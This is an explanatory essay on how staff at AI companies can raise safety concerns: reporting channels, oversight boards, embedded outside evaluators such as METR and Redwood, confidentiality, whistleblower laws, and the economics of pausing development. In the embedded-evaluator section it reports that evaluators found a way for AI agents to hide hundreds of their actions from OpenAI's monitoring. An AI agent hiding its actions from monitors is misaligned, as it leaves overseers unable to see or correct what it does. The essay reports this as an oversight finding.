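Most internal reporting channels only pass on information. Anthropic's safety policy has for some time let staff report breaches of it anonymously. Anonymity lowers the risk of retaliation, but not by much if only four people could have known about the problem. It also makes it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions, unless the channel lets them exchange messages with the employee without learning who it is.

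### Boards and trusts

Anthropic and OpenAI have bodies that are supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The trustees can help an objector only if they learn about the problem and are willing to act. They are allowed to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, but they had not done so when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and he thought they should at least request one next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway and found a problem that the trustees could have found too. KSL reports that METR, which had also seen a private version of the report, found that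 the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, which makes it harder for the foundation to check the company.

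OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power may not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some probably signed out of loyalty, or because the board had explained itself so badly. A board that wants to stop a project needs the support of much of the staff, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to withhold it.

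### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. If the company has told its staff to cooperate with him, an engineer can show him a problem without leaking anything. He can then publish what her manager might have ignored. In principle, this protects her and makes her objection more likely to work, but it depends on the terms of his agreement with the company.

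In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes two unnamed people as saying that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it did reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. Its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

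Anthropic published its terms with METR on 15 October. A week later METR and Redwood Research described a pilot at OpenAI that had taken place in the summer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* report these terms:

| | OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic's agreement with METR, October |
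| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | One from METR and one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic cannot veto |
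| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public |

The OpenAI pilot produced useful results under the stricter terms. The evaluators found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The escort may have mattered more to staff than the redaction rules did, because an employee with a complaint might have had to raise it in front of a colleague. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

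The Anthropic terms don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had that level of access when it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

METR's largest study at Anthropic began before the October agreement, under different terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR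 said that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, whereas an employee who published it on her own would have risked her job. But readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence, which METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret.

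Companies can also subject evaluators to a form of retaliation by refusing to let them back in. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI planned to give METR and Redwood two days on its premises. They got six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The Indian Express reports that they stood by their findings but said the risk of putting developers off such investigations had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". An evaluator who softens the wording of a report to keep that access is under the same kind of pressure as an employee who stays quiet to keep her job.

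METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing one company's goodwill better than a small consultancy could, but it would still lose the access its work depends on. The International Monetary Fund's internal Independent Evaluation Office has argued that evaluators need institutional safeguards because they can't remain independent for long if honesty endangers their careers or livelihoods. In an open letter in September, more than 200 researchers asked for similar safeguards for AI evaluators, including protection from retaliation. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House later that month calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

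Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six evaluators who had to find every problem themselves would miss most of them, but they could cover much more if staff brought problems to them. Rules that protect staff who talk to evaluators therefore also make the evaluators more useful.

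### What companies have good reason to hide

AI companies have real secrets to protect. A few pages describing a new model design could save a rival months of work, and someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. Thieves could also reach these secrets through evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

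People also change jobs and take what they know with them. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would make leaks less likely, but it would make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the things an outsider could do best.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's November report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would give other developers "a roadmap" and so worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because it should persuade people who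 fear fast progress and don't care about Anthropic's profits.

This reason for hiding evidence has no natural limit, because it gets stronger as the evidence gets more alarming. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in hiding the evidence, as McCandlish acknowledged. One remedy would be to show all of it to a few more people, such as a regulator or a second group of evaluators, who could report whether they agreed with METR without giving rivals anything to copy. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, however, METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

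Evaluators also need to keep secrets from companies. If a developer learns exactly how an evaluator will test its model, it can train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods did too little to protect either side's privacy, especially the evaluators'.

A company's need for confidentiality doesn't justify hiding a danger from everyone who could act on it. The company can reasonably forbid an engineer to publish a model's design, but it has a much weaker case for forbidding her to tell a regulator in confidence that the design makes the model impossible to monitor.

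### What the law protects

Employers can rewrite their own promises, but not the law. These are the main protections for AI staff, together with a bill in the United States Congress:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most powerful models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
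| EU whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and some other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and a few other failures | The employer or a regulator, and the press under stricter conditions |
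| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or their superiors |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who sues under the law must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard would make it harder for a company to win by citing a minor breach of policy. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on their reports.

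The protection is narrow, though. A software engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents is not covered, even if she comes across the evidence. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but a dangerous project may be legal. Neither journalists nor outside evaluators such as METR are on SB 53's list of recipients, so the law doesn't directly protect the conversations that OpenAI's staff have reportedly become afraid to have.

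European law covers more people and more ways of speaking out. Someone can go public if she has reported a breach and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But the law applies to breaches of the AI Act, so it doesn't cover someone whose concern is that the Act is too weak. An engineer in San Francisco might also struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer in an American court.

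Section 43J is the British rule that overrides clauses like Google's. As IBTimes UK explains, it helps a worker only if she has information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show one of the listed failures. A document showing that a company ignored a dangerous fault would probably qualify, but an article arguing that the whole industry is moving too fast might not.

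The American bill would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees and bar companies from making staff sign away their rights. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

Even a good law mostly helps employees after they have been harmed. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses her job has up to 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. The prospect of a court ordering the company to rehire her three years later would not make it much easier for her to speak up. The whistleblower protection that the US introduced in 2002 had no clear effect on how many employees came forward, so a legal right probably works best alongside money, such as a fund that pays an objector's salary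 and legal costs while her case continues.

### Why one company's reforms may not last

Some of these measures cost a company so little that it can keep them under competitive pressure. A developer that drops its non-disparagement clauses, for example, loses no customers and may find it easier to recruit. But if it holds back a finished model for three months, rivals can take its customers.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could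 become less safe. In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on risks. The change has some merit, because a company that no longer expects to keep a promise misleads its staff and the public by leaving it in place, and Anthropic changed the policy openly.

If two rival AI developers both follow a rule to pause only when clearly ahead, neither will pause while they are level, even if both would rather stop. A promise to pause if the other does would at least make a joint pause possible.

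The staff also lost a promise they could appeal to. Before February, an engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite the company's promise, and a manager would have found it hard to call that disloyal. Now she has to persuade him that stopping is worth what the company would give up. She may also disagree with the company about whether a danger has arrived. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on her colleagues' November report, that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

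Suppose two companies each gain 20 if both pause and nothing if both carry on. If only one pauses, it loses 30 and its rival gains 25. Each then does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. With a fine of 10 for carrying on, a company whose rival had paused would get 15 by carrying on and 20 by pausing, so a joint pause would hold once it had begun. It still wouldn't begin by itself, because a company that expected its rival to carry on would lose 10 by carrying on and 30 by pausing. The fine would have to exceed 30 to make each company pause whatever it expected its rival to do. Smaller fines could work if the companies trusted each other to pause, and embedded evaluators could help by confirming that they had.

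Companies sometimes pause on their own, but the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 were short and followed incidents involving their own models. A long pause over a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone would be much harder to sustain without a law that applied to everyone.

The federal bill that Anthropic drafted was meant to be such a law, and Wiblin sets out its terms. To halt the training of a model, the US Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin thinks it's unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would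 count as imminent.

The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. It listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but the leaked text didn't connect that clause to the part that would have taken effect.

Wiblin, who opposes the bill, gives a good reason for the strict test. Some people in the Trump administration were openly hostile to Anthropic, and with wide discretion they could have demanded political favours while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. An independent court would make that harder. Companies can also reasonably prefer one national standard to a different one in each state. But neither reason requires letting only one official ask the court for an order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge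 as a safeguard against political abuse and give the public more than one way to stop a reckless company. Anthropic has not fully answered this. It offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have an off switch, but when Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let them halt a model's training or use.

The dispute also matters to whistleblowers. SB 53 protects an engineer who reports a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general. If federal law left the attorney general no power to stop the model, the engineer's job would be just as safe, but she would have less reason to risk reporting the danger.
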